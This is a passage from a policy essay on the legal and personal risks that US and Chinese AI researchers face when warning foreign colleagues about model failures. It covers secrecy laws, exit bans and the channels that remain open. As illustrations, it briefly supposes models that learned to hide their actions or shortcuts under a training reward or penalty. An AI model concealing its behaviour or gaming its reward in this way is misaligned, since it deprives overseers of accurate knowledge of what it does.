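| What the recipient may not know | Failures in models whose files the developer keeps private | Failures during training that do not show in a released model, and failures in closed models |
| Likely personal cost | Dismissal and, for some foreign staff, loss of the right to stay | Dismissal and possibly the loss of foreign travel |
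| Heaviest penalty in the main laws | 15 years in prison for economic espionage, 20 for a wilful export violation | Death, in the gravest cases of supplying secrets or intelligence abroad |
| Protection against officials | Courts that sometimes rule against the government | Written reasons and a right to seek redress, both of which officials can withhold |
| Effect on family | Relatives on dependent visas may have to leave too | Some executives' families need permission to travel |

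As the laws are written, sending a warning from China is more dangerous than sending one from the United States. In either country, a spoken remark about a fault is very unlikely to bring the heaviest penalties, and nobody has published a count of researchers punished for such remarks. But an engineer in California can ask a lawyer where the limits are, and the lawyer can point to rulings such as Judge Chhabria's on intent in the Ding case. An engineer in Hangzhou may be subject to instructions that no lawyer has seen.

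American researchers depend less on private warnings because they can download and test many Chinese models, but testing a finished model will not always reveal what went wrong during training. If a Chinese team found that a certain reward taught a model to hide its actions, then changed the reward before release, outsiders would see only the repaired version.

Strict rules in one country affect warnings in both directions. A useful warning usually leads to questions, as it did when Robert Redfield asked George Gao about family clusters in Wuhan. Suppose an engineer at Google warns a friend at Alibaba that a penalty has made a model hide its shortcuts. The friend can listen at little risk, but replying "we saw that too, with a smaller penalty" discloses an Alibaba result to a foreigner. If the friend stays silent, the Google engineer doesn't learn how widespread the problem is.

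A Chinese citizen at an American laboratory has to consider how both governments might react to a warning. The Chinese government would have little reason to punish someone for helping a Chinese company avoid an accident. It might react differently if the same person told American officials about a dangerous fault in a Chinese model, and the provisions on conduct abroad would let it impose an exit ban when the person next returned to China. A researcher based in China who talks too freely at a conference abroad could face the same penalty.

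### What an American past does for a returnee

A researcher who has returned to China from a US lab such as OpenAI can tell which team there would understand a problem, and former colleagues already have a view of the researcher's judgment.

The same history could make a returnee the first suspect after a leak, since investigators looking for a route to an American company would naturally start with its former employees. There is little public evidence that this happens. The reported travel limits seem to depend on how important a person's work is, and they cover DeepSeek, whose core R1 contributors all trained in China. Seniority may therefore restrict a person's travel more than an American degree does, which would affect returnees who come home to lead laboratories.

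Alexander Yen's *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns scientists that going back to China "can mean losing the freedom to leave". Yen recalls Deng Jiaxian, a physicist who returned after 1949, worked on China's nuclear weapons and was persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. That period was far more violent, so it is a poor guide to what a laboratory head should expect now. Yen's more recent example is Song-Chun Zhu, who left for a well-funded institute in Beijing after his identity had become a source of suspicion in the United States. Someone with his history has reason to be careful about calling old colleagues from either country.

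### The channels that stay open

Chinese companies can still tell foreigners a great deal by publishing it. The October draft does not cover published papers, open-source technology, or foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or an app. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The government is therefore willing to let such releases continue, although officials could use registration to slow one down.

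Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Xi's July speech showed that China was not ready to give up open-source AI, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish (DigiChina). More testing could uncover more dangers, but whether foreigners heard about them would depend on what companies and regulators chose to release with the model.

A paper can include all four levels of detail, including the code that reproduces a failure. An engineer in China is much safer persuading the company to publish these details than sending them to a friend. Posting on X is faster than publishing a paper, but an employee who reveals an unpublished result there breaks the same secrecy rules as one who sends it to a friend, and does so more publicly.

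Conferences in China avoid the travel problem because the approvals restrict Chinese researchers leaving the country, not foreigners entering it. The World AI Conference drew thousands of visitors to Shanghai in July. A DeepSeek engineer who could not get permission to fly to Sydney could still have met an American at the conference, and they could talk about published work without much worry. If the engineer wanted to describe an unpublished failure, the secrecy laws would still apply, because they cover telling a foreigner inside China as well as abroad.
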